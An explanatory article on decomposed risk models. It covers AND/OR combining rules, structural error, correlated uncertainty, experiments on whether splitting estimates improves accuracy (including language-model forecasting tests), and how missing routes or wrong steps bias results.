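# Errors of structure and false independence in risk models built from parts

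## What is a decomposed risk model?

A decomposed risk model estimates a risk by combining estimates of several components under a stated rule. A component may be a step in a sequence, a factor in a product or an event. The alternative is a direct estimate, a single judgement of the whole quantity. Analysts mostly use decomposition when the outcome is too rare or too new to estimate from past cases. For example, they may have good records of how often a pump fails and how often an operator misses an alarm, but no records of the accident that would follow if both happened together.

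Engineers have worked this way on large technical systems since the 1970s, under the names quantitative and probabilistic risk assessment. They list the disturbances that could start an accident, trace the sequences of failures that could follow, and estimate a probability for each sequence. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) reports that before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, nuclear safety specialists thought severe damage to a reactor core was extremely unlikely but had not put a number on it. The study estimated about one such event in every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, much more often than the specialists had expected.

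The same arithmetic works for humbler questions. Suppose a firm wants to know how much it will lose next year to forged invoices. Its finance director could think it over and answer "about $150,000", which would be a direct estimate. Or the director could write:

yearly loss = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If the firm receives 200 forged invoices a year, has a 1% chance of paying each one, and loses $50,000 each time it does, its expected annual loss is 200 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $100,000. This is the average over many years under the same conditions. The loss in a single year can differ from this average by chance, even if all three numbers are exactly right. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the firm will pay no forgeries in about 13 years out of 100, and four or five in some other years.

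The modeller chooses the components. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use nearly the same equation for AI-assisted cyberattacks, but they split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the yearly attempts per attacker, because AI tools could both draw in new attackers and speed up existing ones. Whether a split helps has to be tested. In an early experiment, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave some of their 151 subjects a decomposed version of a problem and the others the direct version. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, later showed that decomposition can lower accuracy as well as raise it.

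### Combining rules

A decomposed risk model multiplies quantities such as attempts and damage, because the loss is proportional to each. It combines events with a logical AND when all of them must happen to produce the outcome, and with a logical OR when any one is enough.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives an example in which both rules apply to a single pipe that runs from a source through component A and then component B to a receiver. The receiver gets no flow if the source delivers none or if either A or B blocks it. For fluid to arrive when it should not, the source must release it and both A and B must let it pass. If these faults are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 100, the chance of no flow is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, and the chance of unwanted flow is 0.01³, or one in a million.

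For independent events with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the two rules are:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

The OR formula finds the probability that the harm doesn't happen, which requires every route to it to fail, and subtracts that from one. Whether or not the components are independent, an AND outcome can never be more probable than its least probable component, and an OR outcome can never be less probable than its most probable one. Most real models combine the two rules. The EA Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together, or if a third holds alone.

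For AND there is also a formula that needs no assumption of independence, the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) P(B|A) P(C|A,B)

Here P(B|A) means the probability of B given that A has happened. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whenever the conditioning events have some chance of happening. P(B|A) is defined as P(A and B) divided by P(A), so P(A and B) equals P(A) times P(B|A). Applying the same step again brings in C. Course notes from the University of Washington (2025) give the version for any number of events.

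The chain rule requires the estimator to use the right conditional probabilities. NASA applies it to a leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel, in a spacecraft's fuel pump. For an explosion to occur, the fuel must leak, the leak must be large enough to explode, and the leaked fuel must reach an ignition source. If the probabilities are 1 in 1,000 for a leak, 1 in 10 that a leak is large, and 1 in 5 that a large leak ignites (the figures are only for illustration), the chance of an explosion is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000. If an engineer instead used the share of all leaks that ignite, including small drips, for the last probability, the result would be wrong even though both the statistic and the chain rule are correct.

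### Structural error and parameter uncertainty

The firm in the invoice example may not know whether it pays 1% or 3% of forged invoices. This is parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the values of the components, given the model's structure. Now suppose the bank refunds half of every loss to forgery. The equation omits the refund, so it gives twice the true loss even with three exact inputs. This is structural error, which comes from the choice of components or the rule for combining them, and would remain if the estimator knew every component exactly. If the director adds a refund rate to the equation, the structural error disappears, but the value of that rate becomes another source of parameter uncertainty.

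Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, write the distinction as an equation:

Z = f(X) + δ

If f is a model, X its inputs and Z the true value of the quantity it estimates, the structural error δ is the difference between Z and f(X) when all the inputs are true. One example is a model of whether doctors should prescribe exercise. Researchers drew random values for its 24 uncertain inputs 100,000 times and found a mean net benefit of £247 per person, with a 95% interval from a loss of £315 to a gain of £1,002. That interval reflects only uncertainty about the inputs. The model also assumed that heart disease, stroke and diabetes occur independently in a given person, and that anyone with two of these diseases developed both on the same date. More random draws would not have widened the interval to account for error in either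 assumption.

Structural error can be far larger than any plausible uncertainty about the inputs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in its guidance NUREG-1855 that analysts may not know whether a reactor needs one pump or two in a particular emergency. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each of which fails with a probability of exactly 1 in 100, independently of the other. If one working pump is enough, the system fails only when both pumps fail, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the emergency requires both, the system fails when either pump fails, with a probability of about 1 in 50. The pumps are equally reliable in both cases, so the roughly 200-fold difference comes entirely from whether the model combines their failures with AND or OR.

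More data helps much more with errors in estimated quantities than with errors in a model's structure. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a larger sample typically reduces the error in an estimated quantity, but a straight line fitted to a curved relationship stays wrong however many points the analyst collects.

### What "independent" can mean

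Risk analysts apply the word "independent" to events, to their own uncertainty and to their mistakes. These are different claims, and any of them can be true while another is false.

Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B|A) = P(B). The chain rule reduces to a product of the separate probabilities only when the events are independent. NASA illustrates how much independence matters with an example of three backup components, each of which fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is one in a billion. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a flaw from the same factory, the probability is at least 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher.

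Components that would be independent if their values were known can become dependent when those values are uncertain. Imagine two coins from the same faulty mould that share the same bias, which is equally likely to be 90% or 10% heads. Someone who knows that the bias is 90% should treat the tosses as independent, because seeing the first coin land heads doesn't change the probability that the second will. The chance of two heads is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For someone who doesn't know the bias, each coin has a 50% chance of heads, but the chance of two heads is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41 rather than 0.25. After one head, the probability that the other coin lands heads rises from 50% to 82%, because the first toss is evidence about the shared bias. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare makes the same point with a single coin, picked from two and tossed repeatedly.

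Someone who does not know the bias has correlated uncertainty about the two coins, because if one coin's bias is higher than expected, so is the other's. Reactor analysts constantly face the same problem when they estimate the failure rates of two identical valves from one set of data, since anything misleading in the data skews both estimates. The NRC calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation. It can be present even if the valves fail independently at any given failure rate.

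Failures can also be dependent when their probabilities are known. An electricity company might know from long records that each of two parallel lines fails on 1 day in 1,000, and that both fail on 1 day in 2,000, because the same storms hit them. The failures are strongly dependent, even though the company has no uncertainty about these values to correlate.

Estimation errors are the differences between estimates and the truth. They are independent if knowing the mistake in one component doesn't help predict the direction or size of the mistake in another. An estimator can make dependent errors without realizing it. The finance director may treat the number of forged invoices and the damage each one does as separate questions, but may have formed both opinions from the same alarming news stories. In an example that MacGregor and Armstrong use, two estimates that are each 20% too high give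 a product that is 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one estimate were too high and the other too low by the same factor, the product would be exactly right.

### Logarithms and the variance of a sum

Errors in a product multiply, which makes them awkward to average or compare. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log(yearly loss) = log(attempts) + log(chance of success) + log(damage per success)

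Logarithms also treat overestimates and underestimates equally. If the true loss is $100,000, estimates of $200,000 and $50,000 are both wrong by a factor of two, but the first is out by $100,000 and the second by only $50,000. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors are the same size. For the same reason, MacGregor and Armstrong measure accuracy by the error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is at least 1. They ran their significance tests on the logarithms of these ratios because some of the ratios were extreme. An AND chain multiplies probabilities, so taking logarithms turns it into a sum too. An OR rule with independent events becomes a sum if the modeller uses the chance that nothing happens, because log(1 − P) is the sum of the terms log(1 − pᵢ).

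Once the model is a sum, a standard formula gives its spread. Let Xᵢ be the logarithm of component i, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and let ρᵢⱼ be the correlation between Xᵢ and Xⱼ. The sum departs from its own mean by the total of the separate departures, Σ(Xᵢ − μᵢ), and its variance is the average of the square of that total. Multiplying out the square gives each (Xᵢ − μᵢ)² once, and for each pair of components the product (Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Xⱼ − μⱼ) twice. The squared terms average σᵢ². The products average ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, by the definition of correlation. Therefore:

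variance of the sum = Σσᵢ² + 2Σρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ, with the second sum over all pairs i < j

The formula holds for distributions of any shape, as long as the variances are finite. Its correlations are between uncertainties about the component values or, if the Xᵢ stand for errors in the logarithms of the estimates, between those errors. The chain rule, not this formula, accounts for whether one event makes another more likely.

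With two components that each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of the sum is 0.5 + 0.5ρ. The standard deviation of the sum is 0.71 if the correlation is zero, 1 if it is perfectly positive, and zero if it is perfectly negative, because every surprise in one component then cancels a surprise in the other. An analyst who assumes independence drops the covariance terms, which are the second sum in the formula, and this makes the stated range too narrow if the correlations are positive. Each pair of components has one such term, so a model with three components has three and a model with ten has 45.

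Many models mix products with OR rules and have no such simple formula, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each component, combines the values by the model's rule, and repeats this thousands of times to build a distribution for the result. The draws must come from a joint distribution, which specifies how likely each combination of component values is. If the computer draws each component separately, the analyst has assumed that the uncertainties are independent.

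## When does splitting an estimate into parts make it more accurate?

Splitting an estimate replaces one hard judgement with several that should be easier. It improves accuracy only if the combined error from the parts and the structure is smaller than the error of a direct estimate. For a model that multiplies its components, the variance formula from the previous section makes this condition exact.

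Imagine that many people estimate the same quantity, some of them directly and the rest with one shared decomposed model. Let b be the structural error on a logarithmic scale, which is the logarithm of the model's answer when every component is right, minus the logarithm of the true value. Someone who uses the model misses the true logarithm by b plus the sum of their errors in the logarithms of the components. If those errors average zero across people, the average squared miss is b² plus the variance of the sum. On average, then, the decomposed estimate is more accurate when:

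b² + Σσᵢ² + 2Σρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ < D²

Here the σᵢ and ρᵢⱼ describe the component errors, and D² is the average squared error in the logarithms of the direct estimates.

People may also share a bias, such as overestimating small percentages. Their component errors then do not average to zero, so b must include the sum of the average errors. A shared bias reduces accuracy as much as a structural error of the same size, unless the two have opposite signs and partly cancel.

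Suppose that direct estimates of some quantity are typically off by a factor of 5, and estimates of each of its three components by a factor of 2. "Typically" means here that the root mean square of the errors in the logarithms equals the logarithm of that factor. In natural logarithms, (log 5)² is 2.59 and (log 2)² is 0.48, which gives these results:

| Estimate | Average squared error in the logarithm | Typical factor |
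|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.59 | 5 |
| Decomposed, independent errors, correct structure | 3 × 0.48 = 1.44 | 3.3 |
| Decomposed, error correlation of 0.5 for every pair | 1.44 + 1.44 = 2.88 | 5.5 |
| Decomposed, independent errors, structural error of a factor of 3 | 1.44 + 1.21 = 2.65 | 5.1 |

Splitting the estimate cuts the typical error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 3.3 if nothing else goes wrong. A correlation of about 0.4 alone removes the whole gain, as does a structural error of a factor of about 2.9. A correlation of 0.2 combined with a structural error of a factor of 2 leaves a typical error of a factor of 4.9, hardly better than the direct estimate.

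Nobody knows b, σ, ρ and D in advance for a real risk, so researchers have compared the two methods on questions whose answers they could look up.

### Experiments with almanac questions

Before their 1975 experiment, Armstrong and colleagues found little evidence on decomposition beyond one study, in which it improved predictions of how long patients with Hodgkin's disease would live. They tested three groups of about 50 Wharton School students. Half of each group estimated each answer directly, and the other half estimated its parts. To find how many Americans had dropped out of high school in 1969, for example, students in the other half estimated the US population, the percentage in school, the percentage of those in high school, and the percentage of those who dropped out. The researchers wrote these breakdowns before they knew the true answers, and chose parts about which people had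 fairly good general knowledge.

Decomposition helped most where the students knew least. For the number of families in the United States, the median error ratio was 1.3 or 1.4 for direct answers and 1.2 or 1.3 for decomposed ones, so there was almost no room for improvement. For the annual weight of tobacco produced by American farmers, the median error ratios in the three groups were 103.2, 18.0 and 9.0 for direct answers and 2.1, 7.4 and 5.7 for decomposed ones. Across 13 comparisons, decomposition was significantly more accurate in nine and less accurate in only one, where its median error ratio was 6.0, compared with 5.9 for direct answers. The tobacco figures also show how much a median from about 25 people can vary between groups.

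Researchers, like students, can make mistakes with large numbers. The correct answer to one question, about how many postcards people had sent to a radio contest, was 66.5 million. MacGregor and Armstrong report that the 1975 paper misprinted it as 66.5 billion, and that later papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it.

In 1988, MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic found further gains from decomposition, with questions such as the value of cars imported into the United States. MacGregor and Armstrong later divided the questions by the size of the answer and by how much people disagreed about it. With decomposition, the median error ratio fell from 99.3 to 3.0 on six questions with large answers and wide disagreement, but rose from 1.8 to 2.3 on five with smaller answers and little disagreement. These ratios compare the geometric mean of a group's answers with the truth, which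 largely averages out random differences between individuals, so one person using the same decomposition would usually do worse than 3.0. The researchers chose the dividing lines after collecting the data, so the pattern needed a new test.

They ran that test in 1994, collecting 1,078 estimates on 10 problems from 280 subjects who had answered newspaper advertisements at the University of Oregon. They randomly assigned each subject to direct or decomposed versions. They predicted that decomposition would help when the answer was both uncertain and extreme (seven digits or more). The table gives the geometric mean of individual error ratios for each problem.

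| Quantity | True value | Direct | Decomposed | Change in error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 times smaller |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.1 times larger |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 9.6 times larger |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 1.9 times larger |
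| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 times smaller |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 | 1.4 times larger |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 times smaller |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 times smaller |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 times smaller |
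| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 times smaller |

Decomposition did better on five of the six large quantities and worse on three of the four small ones. Dividing the direct estimate's error ratio by the decomposed estimate's gives a geometric mean improvement of 4.7 times over the six large quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong report an "error reduction" of 19.78, or roughly a 20-fold improvement, because they subtracted the decomposed ratio from the direct one for each problem and took the median. With subtraction, a fall from 33.88 to 1.70 counts as 32.18, although the error became 20 times smaller, and a fall from 3 to 1 counts as only 2. Likewise, the 458% increase in error that they report for the small quantities is a median difference of 4.58. On the ratio scale, those errors roughly doubled.

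The largest gain in the table is also doubtful. According to the quartiles in the same paper, a quarter of the decomposed estimates of car accidents were no higher than about 1.2 million, a twentieth of the true number. Errors of that size in a quarter of the answers would push the geometric mean error above 2 even if every other answer were exactly right, so the quartiles and the reported mean of 1.86 cannot both be correct. Leaving out the car accident question lowers the average improvement on large quantities from 4.7 to 2.9.

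Only five of the ten differences were individually statistically significant. Decomposition improved the estimates for four of those questions (the coin, the area of the United States, car accidents and wheat) and worsened them for the fifth, Argentine immigration. Decomposition clearly can backfire, but the evidence that it usually does so with smaller numbers depends heavily on the immigration question.

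### What went wrong with Argentine immigration

Knowing little about a quantity is not a sufficient reason to split the estimate into parts. On a scale from 1 to 10, the subjects who answered directly rated their knowledge of Argentine immigration at 2.15 and of world wheat production at 2.24. Yet decomposition made the wheat estimates nearly seven times better and the immigration estimates nearly ten times worse.

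MacGregor and Armstrong attribute the difference to the components. They measured disagreement among subjects by the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of their answers. For wheat, people agreed more about the components than about the total. For immigration, they disagreed about each component as much as about the total, so decomposition replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones. The researchers add that the errors in the components were not independent. In terms of the accuracy condition, each σ was about as large as D, and the correlation terms added to the error. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, and that of the decomposed estimates from about 4,000 to 550,000.

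More than three-quarters of the decomposed estimates were therefore too high, which independent errors would not produce. A likely reason is that the components included the US population. To get from around 260 million people to 2,800 immigrants, the other components must multiply to about 1 in 90,000, and people tend to overestimate very small fractions. If the right fractions were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and someone wrote 1 in 300 and 1 in 30, each answer would look reasonable, but the product would be 11 times too high.

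In the experiment's other problems, direct estimates also tended to be too low and decomposed estimates too high. At least three-quarters of the direct estimates were too low for the coin, the area of the United States, car accidents and men's trousers. At least three-quarters of the decomposed estimates were too high for Argentine immigrants, athletic shoes and wheat. No problem had at least three-quarters of its direct estimates too high or at least three-quarters of its decomposed estimates too low.

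Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, also saw a tendency to underestimate become a tendency to overestimate when they asked for whole probability distributions. Their subjects gave five points on a distribution for each of a set of almanac quantities. Some judged the quantity directly, some judged components that the researchers had chosen, and some chose their own components. Decomposition had no significant effect on the accuracy of the middle estimates or on calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities matched the frequency of correct answers. But the truth often fell above subjects' 99th percentile when they judged directly, and below their 1st percentile when they used decomposition.

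This null result casts some doubt on the usual advice. The abstract of *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a handbook chapter, recommends the method only when people can estimate the components "more accurately or more confidently" than the target. Henrion and colleagues' subjects found the components easier to estimate, according to MacGregor and Armstrong, but their accuracy did not improve. Greater confidence about the components does not guarantee smaller errors in them, nor does it prevent those errors from all being in the same direction.

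Agreement between people is also an imperfect guide. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest comparing the spread of direct and decomposed answers in a small trial and using the direct method if its spread is smaller. That rule would have picked the direct method for car accidents, because the middle half of the direct answers covered a narrower range, in relative terms, than the middle half of the decomposed answers. But that range was 100,000 to 1.5 million, and the true figure was 24.1 million.

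Language models make similar errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 estimation questions. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover typically near two million. Across questions, the errors in two answers to the same question correlated at 0.91 when both came from one model and at 0.59 when they came from different models. Averaging 30 answers from one model therefore reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. The study did not compare direct with decomposed estimates, but averaging many answers from such a model for each component will likewise remove only the random part of each error and keep the part that every answer shares.

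### Probabilities and scenarios

Not every decomposition multiplies its components. To estimate the chance that a factory will flood next year, an analyst can estimate the chance of a wet winter, then the chance of a flood in a wet winter and in a dry one, and average the last two with the first as the weight:

P(flood) = P(wet) × P(flood|wet) + P(dry) × P(flood|dry)

An average behaves better than a product, because independent errors in the two conditional probabilities partly cancel. Write q for the probability of a wet winter, and a and c for the chances of a flood in a wet and a dry winter. If the errors are small and independent, the variance of the result is approximately:

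q²σₐ² + (1 − q)²σ꜀² + (a − c)²σ_q²

Suppose every estimate, including a direct one, has a standard error of 10 percentage points. With q at 50%, a at 50% and c at 10%, the decomposed result has a standard error of about 8 points, a modest improvement. If a is 90% instead, so that almost everything depends on the weather, the standard error is about 11 points and the direct estimate is better. The last term has grown because a mistake about the chance of a wet winter now has twice as much effect on the result.

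Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a general expression for the random error of a decomposed probability in terms of the characteristics of the component judgements. They used it to calculate the percentage change in error compared with a direct judgement. Random error is the inconsistency that would appear if the same person answered again. A person who gives the same wrong answer every time has no random error, so a result about random error is only part of the case that decomposition improves accuracy.

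A later experiment, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities (1996)*, measured both consistency and accuracy. Graduate business students judged the answers to 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or through conditional probabilities based on a related event. The researchers repeated the questionnaire to measure consistency, and scored accuracy with a quadratic rule, which penalizes the squared distance between a stated probability and the actual outcome. The conditional method did better on both measures. The researchers attribute this to averaging, which reduced random error and made people's probabilities less extreme. Neither effect carries over to a chain of multiplied probabilities, in which errors accumulate and the result shrinks with every extra step.

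### How far to split

The modeller still has to decide when to stop splitting. In a product, splitting a component that is typically off by a factor of 2 into two finer ones reduces the error only if the new ones are, on average, off by less than a factor of about 1.6 each, assuming independent errors. If every component were typically off by a factor of 2 however finely the modeller split the problem, the decomposed estimate in the earlier example would be more accurate than the direct one with five components, when it would typically be off by a factor of 4.7, but less accurate with six, when the factor would be 5.5.

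Mosleh and Bier (1992) point out in *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* that analysts had largely relied on judgement to decide how far to split an estimate. They show by example that a poor choice can make the estimate significantly less accurate, and they find that accuracy also depends on how the analyst recombines the parts.

With scenarios, the choice of events matters as well as their number. In the flood example, the weather is informative if knowing it leaves little doubt about whether a flood will happen. Informative events should make the conditional estimates easier, but they also make a mistake in the weights cause a larger error in the final estimate. Andradòttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, built both effects into one model and used it to work out when decomposition is better than a direct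 estimate, and when a more informative set of events is better than a less informative one.

If the analyst knows the weights fairly precisely, the rules for choosing scenarios resemble those for stratified sampling. A survey designer gets the most from a limited sample by dividing the population into groups that differ from each other but whose members are alike. Similarly, the analyst should choose scenarios that sharply separate the possible outcomes. Splitting by weather makes sense if the factory owner has 50 years of rainfall records. But if the scenarios are "the new regulator is strict" and "the new regulator is lenient", and nobody has any idea which is more likely, a sharp split mostly moves the uncertainty into the weights.

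Adding scenarios has diminishing returns. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting (1997)* treats their number as a factor in the precision of a forecast. If an analyst averages n equally likely scenarios, knows the weights exactly, and makes independent errors of equal size, the standard error is proportional to 1/√n. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the standard error stays above about 71% of its starting value however many scenarios the analyst adds. Each scenario also takes time to think through, and tired people make worse estimates.

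People who choose their own parts may also make less accurate estimates. Armstrong and colleagues let 11 students break down two of the questions themselves, and they did worse on both than 11 students given a ready-made breakdown, though the differences were not significant. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) found in *Creating algorithms as an aid to judgment* that people could learn to build complete and useful breakdowns, but that a wrong fact inside one could seriously bias the answer. Henrion and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between breakdowns that subjects chose and those the researchers supplied.

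### Tests on forecasts

Forecasting questions resemble risk assessment more than almanac questions do, because nobody can know the answer yet. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, found only a few studies from the previous 25 years that compared people's decomposed forecasts with those of a control group that forecast the whole. In one, people predicted a series more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random part separately. In another, people did better when they judged the effects of several special events one at a time. The reviewers also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra judgements tire people out.

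The clearest support comes from statistical forecasts of annual figures such as car accidents and airline revenues. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005) chose 12 series subject to opposing influences. For example, more traffic raises the number of accidents, while safer cars lower it. They expected splitting a series to help if the influences on each part all pushed it the same way and the parts could be forecast fairly accurately. Across 800 forecasts, splitting cut the median percentage error by more than half in the nine series that met these conditions fully or in part. It made little difference in the other three. The researchers could use past data to check how predictable each part was before relying on it, which is rarely possible for a new risk.

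More recent tests use language models, which can answer hundreds of questions under controlled instructions. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2024) asked GPT-4 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One prompt told the model to list conditions that were together necessary and sufficient, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply. The other asked only for a probability. The decomposed forecasts had a much better logarithmic score, −0.206 against −0.439, where zero is perfect. niplav had put a 75% chance on the opposite result. However, the direct prompt did not let the model reason before answering, and niplav suspects that this was the main cause of the gap. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* raises the same problem for people, who usually think harder when asked to break a question down.

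A larger study, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), found no benefit from splitting. It tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Compared with a plain request for a probability, asking the models to split the question into events changed the score by +0.007, into components to estimate and combine by +0.008, and into time periods by −0.008. None of these changes was statistically significant, and each had a margin of error of about 0.01. All three prompts moved the forecasts further from 50%.

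Some related prompts worsened the score. One told the models to start from a prior probability and revise it with each piece of evidence, which worsened the score by 0.030. Another, written by experienced human forecasters, asked for the odds of the event given two or three related statements and then for a final judgement, which worsened it by 0.023.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found a small improvement from adding subquestions with newer models. For each of 500 questions, a program wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast using all of this material. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 when it had only the research on the main question. The version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of random resamplings of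 the data, just short of the usual 95% standard. The gain came from better calibration, although the model was slightly worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of decomposition either. The version with subquestions used more research, and GPT-5 did that research two days later, when more news was available. Gemini 3 Pro also didn't have to multiply or average the subforecasts by a fixed rule. It could ignore any that seemed wrong, so a bad breakdown could do less harm than it would in a decomposed risk model.

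### From almanac questions to rare risks

The case for decomposition is strongest for quantities that people can barely guess, and rare risks seem to be among them. Few people have any feeling for the difference between a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. If direct estimates of such probabilities are off by a factor of 50, a decomposed model can have considerable faults and still be more accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest extending their idea of extreme values to very small numbers, such as a 1 in 100 million chance of dying of botulism in a year, but they did not test any. Their evidence concerns counts in the millions and billions, where direct guesses tend to be too low. They would expect guesses of tiny probabilities to be too high.

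Almanac questions are also easier to break down correctly than risks are. The number of high school dropouts equals, by definition, the population multiplied by the right percentages, so b is zero or close to it. A model of how an accident or an attack might happen can omit a route to the outcome or require an unnecessary step. The experiments therefore mostly tested whether people can estimate parts, with little risk that the parts were the wrong ones. Many of the breakdowns also began with a number that most people roughly know, such as the US population, whereas every component of a new risk may be a matter of opinion.

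Risk analysts have some advantages over the students in the 1975 experiment, who had 15 minutes and no reference books. An engineer estimating the chance of a pump failure can consult thousands of hours of records and give each component to a different specialist. Both should make the σs smaller, and using separate specialists may also make the errors less correlated if they do not all rely on the same data.

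The forecasting tests cannot settle the question, because they cover events that happen fairly often. About 29% of the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated resolved as yes. A test of 100 rare events would usually fail to reveal that a forecaster's probabilities were wrong by a factor of ten. If the events are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none will occur. If each has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 99%.

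The Argentine immigration question is the almanac problem whose arithmetic is most like that of a rare-risk estimate. An analyst who multiplies a large number of opportunities by several small probabilities to get a small expected number of accidents does much the same calculation as the subjects who started from the US population. If the analyst overestimates each small probability, the result will be too high for the same reason. Making the chain too long, or forgetting that one step makes the next more likely, lowers the estimate and can offset that error, but there is no reason to expect the upward and downward errors to be the same size.

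## How can a wrong model structure do worse than a direct estimate?

A model of a crime leaves more room for structural error than an almanac question does. Suppose a museum's security chief wants to know how likely thieves are to steal a painting next year, and lists three steps. A gang must try to rob the museum (20%), get into the building (30%) and disable the alarm (10%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.6% chance of theft. This model can be wrong in several ways even if all three numbers are right.

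### A missing route

The chief overlooked theft by staff. If there is also a 2% chance that an employee takes a painting from the storeroom, independent of what gangs do, the true probability of a theft is 1 − (1 − 0.006)(1 − 0.02), or about 2.6%. That is more than four times the model's estimate of 0.6%.

Better information about gangs does not help. If the estimates of the three steps are each typically off by a factor of 1.5, with independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chief's 90% range is about 0.2% to 1.9%. Research that cuts the typical error to a factor of 1.1 narrows the range to 0.46% to 0.79%. Neither range contains the true probability, and the narrower one misses it by more. Even if the chief knew all three probabilities exactly, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 4.3. By the accuracy condition in the previous section, a direct estimate that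 is typically off by a factor of 4 would be better.

Experts leave out routes too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The bomb's designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) collects similar cases from civilian technology. The designers of the DC-10 airliner, for example, had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems.

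### Wrong steps, rules and scenarios

A model can also require a step that is optional. A fast gang may not need to disable the museum's alarm if it can leave before the police arrive. If a step happens with probability s, and the outcome still follows with probability r when the step does not happen, the correct factor is s + (1 − s)r instead of s. With s at 10% and r at 20%, the factor is 28% instead of 10%, which raises the chance of a theft by a gang from 0.6% to 1.7%. Unnecessary steps are part of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, in which dividing an outcome into many stages makes it look unlikely.

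Counting the same obstacle twice also lowers the answer. Perhaps 30% of gangs get into the building and 10% can disable the alarm, but the alarm is the main obstacle to getting in, and gangs that can disable it get in 60% of the time. The correct calculation is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 1.2%. The chief's answer was half of that because the 30% already included the alarm's effect. In an OR rule, double counting raises the answer. If the chief lists "theft by an employee" and "theft from the storeroom" as separate routes and adds them up, an employee's theft from the storeroom is counted twice.

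The reactor pumps in the first section showed how much depends on choosing between AND and OR, but even with the right choice, the calculation may involve shortcuts. Nuclear analysts usually list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause an accident, and calculate the risk from that list. A common approximation is to add the probabilities of the sets. This is nearly exact for two sets with probabilities of 1 in 1,000, but for two sets at 60% it gives an impossible 120%. *Can We Trust PSA?*, an article on probabilistic safety assessment, compared results and found that the cut-set technique was wrong in a significant proportion of cases.

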